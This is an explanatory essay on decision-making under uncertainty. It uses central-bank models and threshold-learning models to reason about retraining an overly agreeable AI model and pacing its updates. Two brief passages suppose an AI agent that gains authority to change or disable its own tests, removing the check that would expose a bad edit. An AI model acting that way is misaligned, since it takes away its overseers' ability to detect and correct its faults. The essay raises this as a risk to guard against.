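If firms expected inflation to stay on target, the bank would raise the rate by 0.8 points and leave inflation 0.2 points above target. But firms that understand the bank expect this and raise their prices, which forces the bank to do more. This continues until expectations are correct, as shown in the last row. By then the bank has raised its rate by the full point it hoped to avoid, and inflation is still a quarter of a point above target. The bank's expected loss is 0.31, compared with 0.25 if everyone had expected a full response from the start.

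Dupraz and colleagues call this the cautiousness bias. It appears when the bank decides case by case, which economists call discretion. Once firms have set their prices, the bank can't change what they expected, and its best choice is to offset only 80 percent of the pressure. Simply announcing a full response does not help, because firms know the bank will later prefer to respond only partially.

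A bank that could bind itself in advance, which economists call commitment, would do better. It would respond fully to shocks that people foresee, and they would expect no gap. It would still weaken its response to surprises, since people cannot build them into their expectations. The argument against caution therefore applies only to the part of policy that others can predict.

Where a formal commitment is impossible, Dupraz and colleagues suggest appointing a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does. This banker overreacts to surprises but creates less of the bias. The larger the share of shocks that people foresee, the less weight the banker should give to uncertainty, with no weight if people foresee every shock.

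When the bias appears depends on how quickly people form expectations. In one version of the model, firms learn of a shock only gradually, so the bank can be cautious at first but eventually has to do as much as it would have done without caution. In another version, firms look ahead and respond at once, and the bank still responds somewhat less than it would without caution. If 95 percent of the shock carries over each quarter, a bank that would otherwise reduce its response by 25 percent reduces it by only about 2 percent. If the shock disappears after one quarter, the bank still reduces its response by the full 25 percent.

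Ferrero, Pietrunti and Tiseno (2019), in *Monetary policy in times of uncertainty*, found a similar role for persistence. Their central bank doesn't know exactly how strongly inflation responds to economic activity. When a shock will fade quickly, the bank should be more cautious than a fully informed one, because it can wait until it knows more. When a shock will last, a gradual response does harm for a long time, and the bank should respond more strongly than a fully informed one to keep long-term expectations steady. Dupraz and colleagues interpret this as an example of the cautiousness bias, in which the bank would still prefer to do less for any given expectations, but the reaction of expectations pushes it to do more.

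#### How strongly others must react

In the simplest model, each extra point of expected inflation adds a full point to actual inflation. Few reactions to an AI company are likely to be that strong. The same calculation with weaker reactions gives the following results:

| Share of the expected gap that feeds back | Action, case by case | Expected loss | Action, with commitment | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
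| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Half | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Always making the full correction gives a loss of 0.25 in every row. Deciding case by case with Brainard's caution is therefore better than a full correction as long as less than about 53 percent of the expected gap feeds back. These shares are invented, and the size of the problem is unknown even for central banks. According to Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024), its model is too stylised to estimate the losses from following Brainard's principle.

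In AI, the most plausible counterparts to the firms in the model are attackers who learn that each repair leaves part of a weakness open, because the extra effort they put into the open part forces the company to do the work it tried to avoid. A public rule to close every confirmed weakness completely within a fixed time could serve as the commitment, provided that breaking it has consequences for the company, such as a penalty in its contracts. The company could still make a measured first repair to weaknesses that attackers could not have anticipated.

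Customers could react in the opposite direction. A business that expects the assistant to remain too agreeable might add a standing instruction telling it to challenge users. This would reduce the fault before the company does anything, and a full repair on top of it could leave the assistant too contrary. If customers compensate in this way because they expect a slow response, the company should make a smaller change.

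The model fits competition between companies less well because it has one central bank and many small firms, none of which is trying to get ahead of the bank. A company that expects its rival to respond slowly might release its own product sooner, and the rival might then have to hurry anyway. A commitment to respond quickly might discourage the other company from starting a race, or it might make both move faster than either would like. The central bank's case for commitment doesn't show which is more likely.

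Gradual changes can also be less effective when people expect more of them. Wieland cites work by Caplin and Leahy in which a small interest rate cut fails to stimulate investment because investors wait for further cuts. Similarly, if an AI company announces five small repairs, its customers could put off testing the assistant until the last one arrives. The company would then lose the feedback between steps that it divided the repair to get.

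## Planning for the worst case

Almost every calculation so far has used probabilities, such as an equal chance that a unit of training removes 0.4 or 1.6 points. A company trying a new kind of training may have no records from which to estimate them. If it knows only a range for the training's strength, it can't calculate an expected loss and needs another way to compare its options.

One candidate is the minimax policy, whose worst possible loss is smallest. The statistician Abraham Wald defended it in 1950 as reasonable when the probabilities don't exist or are unknown. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, illustrates it with a hiker who wakes in a dense forest one mile from a long straight road and can't remember which way it lies. Walking a mile in any direction and then circling the starting point at that distance always leads to the road, but it can take 7.28 miles.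 The minimax route takes at most 6.40 miles, though other routes are shorter on average if every direction is equally likely. Engineers use the same idea to design systems for conditions they can't predict, and economists borrowed their methods under the name robust control.

### Early results that favoured bolder policy

The first applications to interest rates seemed to contradict Brainard. According to Barlevy, the economist Thomas Sargent was among the first to argue, in 1999, that a central bank that distrusts its model should respond more strongly to news than one that trusts it.

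Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, calculated the effect of planning for the worst case in a two-equation model of the American economy. If the central bank trusted the model, its best simple rule was to raise the interest rate by 2.71 points for each point of inflation above target. A rule that guarded against the worst combination of outside shocks and errors in the model raised it by 6.42 points. They attribute the stronger response to the bank's greatest fear, an economy that is unstable without policy and barely responds to it, where only a very strong response helps. But when they considered only errors that stay constant over time, the response to inflation became weaker, in some versions weaker than if the bank had trusted the model.

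Giannoni (2002), in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, modeled the choice of an interest-rate rule as a game. The bank chooses a rule, and an imaginary opponent then picks the most damaging values of two uncertain parameters within their 95 percent confidence intervals. With the response to output held fixed, the best interest-rate response to each point of inflation rose from 2.2 to 8.3 points. The opponent picks values that make outside disturbances affect inflation and output unusually strongly, so the bank accepts larger swings in interest rates to contain them. In *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, Giannoni concluded that a stronger response is also likely when the bank is unsure how the disturbances behave.

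### Minimax in Brainard's own problem

Barlevy replied that this boldness came from features of the models rather than from worst-case planning itself, and tested the claim by applying minimax to Brainard's problem. Each unit of training again removes k + e points, but k is now only a central estimate, and the company knows only that e lies between a negative lower bound and a positive upper bound.

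For any amount of training r, the largest loss comes at one end of the range. Either the training is as weak as it could be and leaves too much of the fault, or it is as strong as it could be and pushes the score too far below zero. If one of these losses is larger than the other, the company can reduce the worst loss by adjusting r. The best r therefore makes the two misses equal:

x − (k + low)r = (k + high)r − x

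r = x/(k + (low + high)/2)

The assistant has a score of 10 and a strength between 0.4 and 1.6, so k is 1 and e lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The minimax amount is 10 units, which leaves a score of 6 or −6 at the extremes and a worst loss of 36. Brainard's 7.4 units would leave a score of about 7 if the training turned out weak, for a worst loss of about 50. When the range is symmetric around the central estimate, minimax gives the same full correction as if the strength were known to equal that estimate.

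An asymmetric range changes the minimax amount. It drops to 8.3 units if the strength could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.0, and rises to 12.5 if the strength could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4. The company does less when the training might be far too strong and more when it might be far too weak. Barlevy expects ranges estimated from past data to be roughly symmetric, unless outside disturbances make one kind of error harder to detect than the other.

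The formula holds only if the company knows that the training works in the right direction. Suppose the strength could be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.6, so the training might make the assistant more agreeable. Doing nothing leaves a loss of exactly 100. One unit of training could raise the score to 10.2 and the loss to 104, and larger amounts could do more damage, so the minimax policy is r = 0.

The switch between the two answers is abrupt. In this table the highest possible strength stays at 1.6 while the lowest falls:

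| Lowest possible strength | Minimax amount | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10.0 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 11.1 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 12.4 | 98 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 100 |

As the weakest possible effect approaches zero, the company applies more training to compensate, but once the range includes a slightly harmful effect, it applies none. When the lowest possible strength is −0.01, stopping reduces the worst-case loss by only about 2.5 points compared with continuing to use the formula. Yet if the true strength is 0.8, stopping leaves a loss of 100, while the formula would have removed nearly the whole fault. Barlevy concedes that minimax has a "tail-wagging-the-dog aspect" in such cases.

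Even so, the zero arises for the same reason as Brainard's attenuation, because only acting creates exposure to e. Barlevy concludes that asymmetries of this kind determine whether uncertainty calls for a weaker or a stronger response, both for a policymaker who minimises expected loss and for one who minimises worst-case loss.

### A worst case that calls for more

Barlevy's example of a stronger response concerns disturbances of unknown persistence. A central bank must set its policy before it sees this period's disturbance to inflation, so it offsets a fixed share, a, of last period's. If it knew the persistence p, it would set a equal to p. Apart from constants, its average loss is

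(p − a)²/(1 − p²)

Suppose the bank knows only that p lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If it sets a at the midpoint, 0.5, the error is 0.3 at either extreme, but the loss is 0.25 if p is 0.8 and only 0.09 if p is 0.2. This is because persistent disturbances build up, so the same error in a leaves a larger deviation. The minimax policy raises a to about 0.57, where the two losses are equal. If the bank instead considered 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely and minimised the expected loss, it would choose about 0.64. This response is even stronger than the minimax one, so concern about extreme cases cannot be what pushes a above the midpoint.

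Barlevy also simplified Giannoni's problem to one in which the bank doesn't know how much output it must give up to reduce inflation. Under minimax, the bank plans for the worst possible trade-off, so it protects output more and tolerates more inflation. Whether this is bold depends on which goal is considered. For the assistant, suppose each point of flattery removed pushes some other behaviour one point off target, and both misses matter equally. The company should then remove 5 of the 10 points. If the side effect could be anywhere from half a point to 2 points for each point removed, a company using minimax plans for 2 points and removes only 2 points of flattery.

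### When one mistake is harder to correct

In early 2015 the Federal Reserve was considering when to raise its interest rate from close to zero. Evans, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Management for Monetary Policy Near the Zero Lower Bound*, compared the two possible mistakes. If the bank waited too long and inflation rose, it could raise the rate, but if it raised the rate too soon and the economy weakened, it would have little room to cut, because interest rates cannot go far below zero. It could still buy bonds or make promises about future rates, but the effects of those tools were less certain.

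A small example shows why uncertainty matters here. Suppose the economy will certainly need an interest rate of 1 percent next year. The bank can set that rate. Now suppose the economy is equally likely to need 3 percent or −1 percent. The average is still 1 percent, but if the economy needs −1 percent, the bank's rate will be a full point too high because it can't go below zero. A wider spread makes this gap larger. It also raises the higher possible rate, but that does no harm because the bank can always match it.

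The risk of a return to zero interest rates affects the best policy today in two ways. People who fear a slump spend less and hold down prices now, which the central bank has to offset. A stronger economy now also makes a return to zero less likely. Evans and colleagues calculated that the Federal Reserve should wait two to three quarters longer before raising rates than it would if it ignored this risk.

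Waiting was better in both models, but the benefit differed greatly. In the model where people look ahead, taking account of the risk cut the expected loss by two-thirds. In the model where the economy responds only to its own past, it cut the loss only from 0.28 to 0.27. In both cases the bank also had to be ready to raise rates quickly once the danger had passed, and the models include no penalty for changing rates quickly.

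These calculations use probabilities, so they don't depend on accepting minimax. The limit at zero creates the asymmetry, and it also means that a bank whose rate is falling towards zero should cut sooner and further than it otherwise would. Near the limit, uncertainty can therefore be a reason to take a larger step in one situation and to postpone a step in another, and both keep the bank away from a position that is hard to leave.

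### Choosing the cases to guard against

A common objection to minimax is that one very unlikely case can determine the whole policy. Barlevy answers that a policymaker who has no probabilities can't call a case unlikely, and that a policy suited to the worst case usually also does well in similar cases. The first answer is sound if the policymaker knows nothing about the odds, but that is rare.

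The economist Christopher Sims argues that policymakers should assign their own probabilities even when the evidence is thin. He still finds the minimax policy useful, because one can work out what beliefs would justify it and ask whether they are reasonable. Giannoni's results allow a rough version of this check. The bolder rule lowers the loss from 3.30 to 3.02 in the worst case, but raises the loss from 2.28 to 2.46 if the central estimates are correct. If those were the only two possibilities, the bolder rule would have the lower expected loss only if the probability of the worst case were above about 40 percent. That seems far too high for a case that puts two parameters at the edge of their confidence intervals.

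Barlevy replies to Sims that many people dislike bets with unknown odds, as experiments have confirmed, and that rationality does not require them to act as though they knew the odds. On this view, the choice between minimax and expected loss is a matter of taste. This defence is weaker for a company whose decision affects millions of other people than for a person choosing between lottery tickets.

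Minimax also depends heavily on which cases the policymaker admits. The hiker knows that the road is a mile away, but a central bank must choose which models of the economy to consider. Onatski and Williams found that the boldness of earlier minimax rules probably came from overemphasising uncertainty about slow movements in the economy. One remedy is to admit only models that past data cannot reject. Another is to admit every model but give less weight to those further from the best model. Both make the choice less arbitrary, though someone still has to set the cut-off or the weights. For the assistant, no realistic test could distinguish a lowest strength of 0.01 from one of −0.01, yet the minimax policy depends on the difference.

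The statistician Leonard Savage considered minimax too pessimistic and proposed minimising the largest regret instead. Regret is the loss minus the smallest loss possible in the same case. Suppose the training's strength is either −0.2 or 1.6, and the company cannot run it in reverse. Under minimax, the company again applies no training. But doing nothing has a regret of 100 if the training would have worked, so the company minimises its largest regret by applying about 3.8 units. The worst loss rises from 100 to about 116, while the loss if the training works falls from 100 to about 16. Many developers would probably accept that trade if they could repair the fault later, but not if the extra 16 points represented irreversible harm.

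### Robust strategies at the Federal Reserve in 2025

Current thinking at the Federal Reserve relies more on probabilities than on minimax. *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications* (Garga, Herbst and colleagues, 2025), prepared for the Fed's review of its strategy, mentions robust control in a footnote, warning that the method's advice can be sensitive to assumptions about the worst case. The paper uses expected losses based on subjective probabilities, and defines a robust strategy as one that keeps expected losses small across a range of risks. The most likely forecast is usually a good guide when the risks on either side are balanced, but it is not enough when one side is more probable or more damaging.

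They doubt that any simple rule does well in every situation. In their simulations, a rule that changes interest rates gradually did better if the economy developed as expected, and a rule that responds at once did better in a recession. They also simulated a bank that at first considers a recession likely and, reasonably given that belief, sets a lower rate as a precaution. When no recession comes, the bank has to raise its rate above the path it would have followed if it had known this from the start.

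Garga and colleagues also note that policymakers may fail to imagine some outcomes, and warn that planning only for listed risks creates false precision. Minimax has the same weakness because it considers only the worst of the listed outcomes.

### Updates that could backfire

A developer who followed minimax strictly might never release anything, because almost any update could conceivably make matters worse. Minimax is less restrictive when only the side effects are uncertain. Suppose each unit of training certainly removes one point of flattery but also moves another behaviour by up to half a point in an unknown direction. After r units, the worst loss is (10 − r)² + (0.5r)², which is smallest at r = 8, so the company still makes most of the repair.

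Testing on a copy can greatly change the minimax policy. If a trial rules out every strength below 0.4, the worst loss falls from 100 to 36. A trial that shows only that the training doesn't backfire helps much less, because the training might still do almost nothing. After such a trial, the formula gives about 12.4 units, close to its maximum, although the company has only just learned that the training is not harmful. Applying that much would be reckless if the training also has side effects that nobody has measured.

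Doing nothing is a safe choice only if its loss is known, and the loss is unknown for an assistant that the company keeps retraining on users' ratings. If the assistant's fault might grow from 10 to 15 by next month, leaving it alone has a worst loss of 15², or 225. A repair that stopped the growth but might add 2 points would have a worst loss of 12², or 144. The uncertain repair is therefore the better choice in worst-case planning, unless the company can pause the retraining.

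### Avoiding states that are hard to leave

AI developers can also end up in situations where mistakes are hard to correct. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall the copies. An agent that gains the authority to change its own tests may remove the check that would have exposed a bad edit.

Suppose a company could learn whether a planned change is faulty by waiting a month, and delaying a sound change that long would mean a loss of 2 units. If the company could undo a faulty change at a loss of 2 units, it should wait only when a fault is more likely than not. If the damage were permanent and the loss were 20 units, it should wait whenever the probability of a fault exceeded about 9 percent. It might therefore be right to delay a change that is probably safe, as the Federal Reserve had reason to delay a rate rise that would probably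 have done no harm.

The comparison with a central bank is weaker once the waiting is over. The models by Evans and colleagues let the bank catch up quickly without penalty, but a company that postpones a change and then makes it all at once cannot check the results along the way. In other cases, the delay itself causes the irreversible state. If attackers are using a weakness to steal a model's weights, the company should cut off access immediately, even if this shuts out many legitimate users, because it can restore their access later but cannot get the weights back.

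## Whether small steps make it safer to approach an unknown threshold

In most of the examples so far, the company was unsure how far an update would move the assistant. Now suppose it knows the size of each move exactly but doesn't know where harm begins. Whether it helps to take small steps and check after each one depends on what happens at the threshold, and in the simplest case it doesn't help at all.

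### An edge that one can cross only once

*Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) considers a platform that emails its subscribers. More emails bring more benefit, but each subscriber has a limit and unsubscribes for good if the emails exceed it. The platform knows how limits vary across the population but not any particular subscriber's limit.

In the model, the platform chooses a level x in each period, and the subscriber's threshold stays fixed. F(x) is the probability that the threshold lies below x. As long as x is at or below the threshold, the platform earns a reward r(x), which normally grows with x. The first time x exceeds the threshold, the subscriber leaves and all rewards stop. Later rewards count for somewhat less than earlier ones.

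One might expect the platform to start low and raise the level for as long as the subscriber stays. Johari and Schmit proved that it should instead pick one level at the start and keep it. The best level is the one that maximises

r(x)(1 − F(x))

which is the reward multiplied by the probability that the subscriber tolerates it.

To prove this, suppose the best plan used a level y now and a higher level z in the next period. If the threshold is below y, the subscriber leaves now under either level, so the choice makes no difference. If the threshold is above y, the platform will know next period only that y is safe, and by assumption z is then the best choice. The cases in which y is unsafe don't affect the comparison, so z is already the best choice now, and starting at y only delays the move to z.

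For example, let the threshold be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let r(x) = x. The platform then maximises x(1 − x), so the best level is 0.5, with a 50 percent chance of losing the subscriber. If it climbs to 0.5 in ten equal steps, its chance of getting there is

(0.95/1) × (0.90/0.95) × … × (0.50/0.55) = 0.50

Every intermediate term cancels, so the risk depends only on the total distance, and ten steps carry the same risk as one. Taking ten steps also gives up reward. If each period counts for 90 percent of the one before, going straight to 0.5 has an expected total reward of 2.5, compared with about 1.9 for getting there in ten steps.

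A small first step carries little risk, but the risk rises with each step that turns out to be safe. If the threshold is equally likely to lie in any of 20 equal steps, the first step has a 5 percent chance of crossing it. After nine safe steps, the tenth has about a 9 percent chance, because the threshold must lie in one of the 11 steps that remain.

A 50 percent chance of ruin is acceptable here only because the platform loses nothing except future rewards. If crossing the threshold also does a fixed harm of 5, twice the expected reward, the best level drops to 0.25, and if the harm is 10 or more, the platform should not move at all. The proof still holds, so a worse catastrophe is a reason to move less far, but not to split the move into smaller steps.

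### When it is better not to test at all

Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, reached a similar result for natural resources. One example is a freshwater reservoir that salt water will permanently spoil if people draw too much in a year. Nobody knows how much is too much, but past use shows that some level is safe. If crossing the threshold is equally disastrous however far one goes past it, a sole owner should raise use at most once and, if the reservoir survives, stay at the new level for good.

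Sometimes the owner should not test even once. A slightly higher level is worth trying only if the proportional gain in benefit exceeds the discounted probability that the increase crosses the threshold. In Diekert's worked example, the benefit is the square root of the water used, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range. Suppose that range is 0 to 1 and next year counts for 95 percent as much as this one. If the owner already knows that 0.2 is safe, using another 0.01 raises the benefit by about 2.5 percent and has a 1.25 percent chance of crossing the threshold, so the increase is worth trying. If the owner knows that 0.4 is safe, the same increase raises the benefit by about 1.25 percent and has about a 1.7 percent chance of crossing, so the owner should not use more. Increases stop being worthwhile at about 0.34.

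The owner who already has more would gain less and could lose more. By the same reasoning, a company whose assistant already does most of what its users need has a weaker case for moving towards an unknown threshold than one whose product barely works.

Limiting the size of steps can still reduce the risk indirectly. Suppose the owner is very impatient and values next year only half as much as this one. Without a limit, the owner would raise use from zero to 0.67 at once. With a limit of 0.2 per year, the owner reaches 0.4 after two steps and then chooses to stop at 0.53, having gained something worth protecting. The chance of disaster falls from 67 to 53 percent, but only because the total increase in use is smaller. For the patient owner in the previous example, a limit of 0.1 would hardly change the total.

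When several people share the reservoir, each gets the full benefit of any extra water they use but bears only part of the loss if the reservoir collapses. Ten users who value next year's benefits at 80 percent of this year's may keep testing unless they know that 0.64 is safe, whereas a sole owner would stop at 0.38. AI companies could face the same problem if a harm, such as a loss of public trust in automated advice, depended on their combined actions.

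Diekert acknowledges that few real resources follow this pattern, in which one test leads to either collapse or stable use. The basic model leaves out several features that can make small steps worthwhile.

### Harm that grows with the overshoot

An earlier version, *Threatening Thresholds?* (Diekert, 2015), compares the problem to walking towards a cliff when it is "pitch-dark". Falling off a cliff is equally bad whether the last stride was long or short. Walking into a lake in the dark is different, because someone who takes short steps gets wet feet before reaching deep water.

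In the uniform example, if a company moves to 0.5 in one step and crosses the threshold, it overshoots by 0.25 on average. With ten steps, the average overshoot is 0.025, provided the company notices the harm before its next step. The chance of crossing is still 50 percent. If the harm grows with the square of the overshoot, taking ten steps instead of one reduces the average harm to a hundredth.

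The company also has to weigh the smaller overshoot against the delay. Suppose each unit of overshoot does 40 units of harm, and each planned step costs 0.05 units in delay. The totals are:

| Steps | Expected harm from overshoot | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.05 | 5.05 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Ten steps are best here, and twenty are worse. If crossing the threshold also did a fixed harm of 100, every row would rise by 50. Dividing the distance into steps would still save about 4 units, but most of the danger would remain, and the company would do far more good by stopping earlier.

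Diekert confirms that repeated testing can be best when a larger overshoot leaves less value after the collapse, but only if this effect is strong enough. The paper also describes a model by the economist Rafael Rob in which firms build capacity without knowing the size of their market. Building far too much costs more than building too little several times, so they should expand gradually.

### Crossings that one can undo

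Small steps also help when the company can go back, because they show it more levels that are safe. A company that jumps straight to 0.5 and crosses the threshold knows only that its starting point was safe. If it had climbed in ten steps instead, it could return to the last level that caused no harm, which would be 0.225 on average.

But being able to go back can also justify a larger first step. Johari and Schmit studied a case in which a subscriber who receives too many emails sometimes stays. The platform earns nothing in that period but learns that it went too far.

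A simplified case shows why this favours boldness. Suppose the subscriber always stays after the first crossing, and the platform then halves the level and keeps it there. With each period again counting for 90 percent of the one before, the expected total reward from a first level x is

10x(1 − x) + 2.25x²

The first term is the reward if the subscriber tolerates x, and the second is the reward from going back to half of x. The total is highest when x is about 0.65, compared with 0.5 when every crossing is final. Starting at a high level shows which subscribers tolerate a lot, and a mistake loses little reward.

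Johari and Schmit computed the best policy for the full version and found the same pattern when subscribers rarely leave. When subscribers usually leave and the platform gives enough weight to later rewards, the best first level is instead lower than it would be if every crossing were final. The platform can earn something for a long time even from a subscriber with a low limit, so it avoids losing that subscriber early.

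The best policy resembles a search that repeatedly narrows the range where the threshold could be, but it stops before finding the threshold. At some point, a slightly better estimate isn't worth the risk of another crossing, even if the subscriber would certainly stay. In one example, a subscriber's threshold is 0.9, and the platform never comes close to it.

*Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold* (Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello, 2014) analyses a related case in which a manager can pay to repair pollution damage. It examines how the best amount of testing depends on the cost of repair, what the manager already knows about the threshold and how much weight the manager gives the future. For an assistant, any harm the faulty version did to its users counts along with the cost of repair.

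### Warnings before the edge

In the models so far, a safe step gives no hint of how near the edge is. A warning changes this completely.

Suppose a harmless sign appears whenever the company is within 0.1 of the threshold. If the company moves in steps of 0.05 and stops at the first sign, it never crosses. In the uniform example, it stops at about 0.43 on average. A jump to 0.5 crosses the threshold half the time, so its average reward is only 0.25 per period before discounting. The steps have to be small compared with the distance at which the sign appears. With steps of 0.2, the company would cross the threshold without seeing a sign about half the time.

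There may be no warning that a threshold is near. *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management* (Brozović and Schlenker, 2007) describes ecosystems in which monitoring the healthy state gives little or no indication of how close a collapse is. An AI company could look for warnings in its records of past failures, for instance by checking whether assistants that became harmfully contrary had first started to dispute trivial points. But if fine-tuning changes the behaviour abruptly, there may be no such stage. A sign that often appears when no threshold is near also makes the company stop too early.

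### When learning more calls for more caution

Brozović and Schlenker (2011), in *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold*, found that the best amount of precaution can first rise and then fall as uncertainty about the threshold shrinks. A company that learns more about where harm begins may therefore need to become more cautious before it can become less so.

The assistant can illustrate this. Suppose the company plans to apply 10 units of training, and its best guess is that harm begins at 12. It could cut the training to 8 units, which would leave more of the flattery in place. If its uncertainty follows a bell curve, the benefit of the cut depends on the standard deviation:

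| Standard deviation | Chance of harm at 10 units | Chance of harm at 8 units | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 42% | 4 points |
| 4 | 31% | 16% | 15 points |
| 1 | 2% | almost 0 | 2 points |

If the harm is ten times as bad as giving up 2 units, the cut is worthwhile only in the middle row. In the first row, harm could begin almost anywhere, so the cut hardly changes the risk. In the last row, the company is already fairly sure that 10 units are safe.

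Brozović and Schlenker modeled a lake that absorbs phosphorus from human activity. Above a certain phosphorus level, the lake begins to recycle more phosphorus, but it can recover. In an example where the planned level is 0.2 below the expected threshold, someone whose estimate of the threshold has a standard deviation of 0.4 should become more careful after learning a little more, while someone with a standard deviation of 0.1 should become less careful. Brozović and Schlenker suggest that people with the same goals and the same model of the lake can therefore disagree about whether to cut pollution now or wait for more research.

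Their threshold is reversible, which matters for the first row. Great uncertainty makes a small cut nearly useless, but if the harm were permanent, the company might still have good reason to make a very large cut or apply no training.

### Which version fits an AI system

No single version fits all changes to an AI system. An agent that gains the authority to disable its own tests may be impossible to correct, however small the step that gave it that authority. This case is close to Johari and Schmit's basic model, so introducing the change in ten parts offers little protection, and the company should decide whether to allow it at all. A repair that might make the assistant too contrary is closer to the version with overshoot. Small steps with checks between them are useful in this case because slight contrariness does less harm than severe contrariness and the company can undo the repair.

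Most updates also change many behaviours at once, each of which may have its own threshold. Suppose an update moves twenty behaviours by 0.05 each, and each has an independent threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The chance of crossing at least one is about 64 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single behaviour. If the reward is again equal to x, the best distance to move each behaviour falls from 0.5 to about 0.05. Real behaviours aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate how a change that looks small on every measure can be large in total.

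Past safety is also less informative when a policy can change in many dimensions. Ten updates in one direction take the assistant through the same range of policies as one large update, but if each update goes in a new direction, the safety of earlier ones is little evidence that the next will be safe. A series of updates can also cross a threshold and then return the assistant to where it began, so comparing only the first and last versions can understate the risk.

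The threshold may also move. For example, a level of agreement that was harmless in casual conversation can become dangerous when users start relying on the assistant for medical advice. Johari and Schmit considered the extreme case where the threshold takes a new, independent value every period. A constant level is still best, but in the uniform example the best level falls from 0.5 to about 0.24, because staying at the same level now carries a new risk each period. The more the future counts, the lower the level should be. If the threshold varies only slightly around a fixed value, keeping to one level remains nearly optimal.

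Between these extremes, the best policy generally rises over time, so moving gradually has some value. Many safe periods at 0.4 suggest that the threshold usually lies well above 0.4, whereas a single safe period might have been luck. A company gets this kind of evidence by staying at one level, so it gets little of it from taking many small steps in quick succession.

Many environmental economists model a moving danger as a risk of collapse in every period. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, found that a manager should be more cautious if using less of a resource lowers the chance of a shift to slower growth. If the resource might collapse entirely and the manager can't affect the chance, the manager should use more of it now. Similarly, a recurring danger is a reason for an AI company to be cautious only if the company's choices affect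 it.

Finally, an AI company can sometimes look for the threshold in a setting where crossing it does little harm. Johari and Schmit simulated a platform that serves 2,000 subscribers, one after another, without knowing how their limits vary. The most successful of the three methods they compared first found the exact limits of 110 subscribers, then used a single constant level for everyone else. A platform could find those limits by raising the level in tiny steps until each subscriber left. Tiny steps are valuable there because they locate each limit precisely, which helps the platform choose a level for later subscribers. A company could do the same with unreleased copies of its assistant, training each in small increments until it begins to misbehave, though this helps only if the released version's threshold is close to theirs.

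## Harm that appears late or depends on speed

In the previous section's models, a company that crosses a threshold usually finds out before its next step, but some harms take longer to appear. If an update makes the assistant slightly worse at medical questions, weeks may pass before anyone connects a patient's decline with the assistant's advice. A week with no sign of harm is then only weak evidence that the update was safe.

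Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, model this problem with a planner who controls a level, such as the amount of greenhouse gas in the air or the number of people infected in an epidemic. Raising the level beyond anything tried before may cross an unknown threshold. Crossing it triggers a catastrophe that arrives after a random delay, and the planner sees only the arrival. They compare this to a skater on thin ice. The first crack is the trigger, though a real skater might hear it. The ice breaks later, and the damage depends on how far the skater is from the shore by then.

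### The chance that harm is already on its way

Liski and Salanié call the probability that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has arrived, the legacy of the past.

Suppose an update crosses a threshold, and harm takes 30 days on average to appear after a crossing. Liski and Salanié assume an exponential delay, which means that harm that has not yet appeared has the same chance of appearing in the next day, however long it has been pending. The chance that the update shows no harm for t days is then e^(−t/30), or about 63 percent for 14 days.

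Now imagine 1,000 such updates. On average, 100 cross the threshold and 900 do not. After 14 days, about 63 of the 100 are still quiet, and so are all 900 of the others. The legacy is 63 out of 963, or 6.5 percent. With q for the chance of a crossing and m for the average delay, the general formula is

legacy = q·e^(−t/m) / (1 − q + q·e^(−t/m))

| Quiet days | Legacy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 14 | 6.5% |
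| 30 | 3.9% |
| 60 | 1.5% |
| 90 | 0.6% |

Turned around, the formula gives the wait needed to bring the legacy down to a chosen level, L:

t = m × ln[q(1 − L) / (L(1 − q))]

To reach 1 percent, the company has to wait about 72 days. Doubling the average delay to 60 days would double the wait, while doubling the chance of a crossing to 20 percent would lengthen it only to 96 days. In this example, a mistake about the delay therefore matters more than a similar mistake about the risk.

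Each update raises the legacy, which is the chance that an earlier update has already crossed the threshold but the harm hasn't appeared yet. Suppose the company makes an update every 14 days, and each has a 10 percent chance of crossing the threshold if no earlier one has. As long as no harm is visible, the legacy just before each update rises towards 19 percent. With 90 days between updates, it stays at about 0.6 percent. With only three days between them, it slowly approaches 100 percent, because each update adds more risk than three days without visible harm can rule out.

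Waiting longer between updates only lets the company learn more about its position before it changes the policy again. It does not make any single update less likely to cross the threshold, just as small steps did not when the result was instant. How useful that knowledge is depends on what the company can still do about a harm that is already on its way.

### When a higher legacy favours boldness

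Liski and Salanié use two benchmark levels to work out what the planner should do. The stopping level is where the planner would stop if it were sure that no earlier step had triggered a catastrophe, as it would be if results were instant. The bracing level is the level the planner would choose if a catastrophe were certain to come and the planner could only prepare for it.

Their first theorem covers problems in which the stopping level is lower than the bracing level, and the planner starts below both. The best policy then never retreats. It raises the level and finally stops somewhere between the two benchmarks, and the higher the legacy at that point, the higher the final level. Leaving out discounting, the planner stops when

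gain from a little more = (1 − legacy) × chance of crossing × damage + legacy × extra damage

The first term on the right is the risk of triggering the catastrophe, which exists only if nothing has triggered it yet. The second is the extra damage from being at a higher level when a catastrophe that has already been triggered occurs.

For example, suppose one more unit of use has a 1 percent chance of crossing the threshold, the catastrophe would do 500 units of damage, and the extra damage is 2. The expected cost of that use is 5 with no legacy and 3.5 with a legacy of 50 percent. A company that gains 4 from it should therefore refuse it if there is no legacy and accept it if there is a 50 percent chance that harm is already coming.

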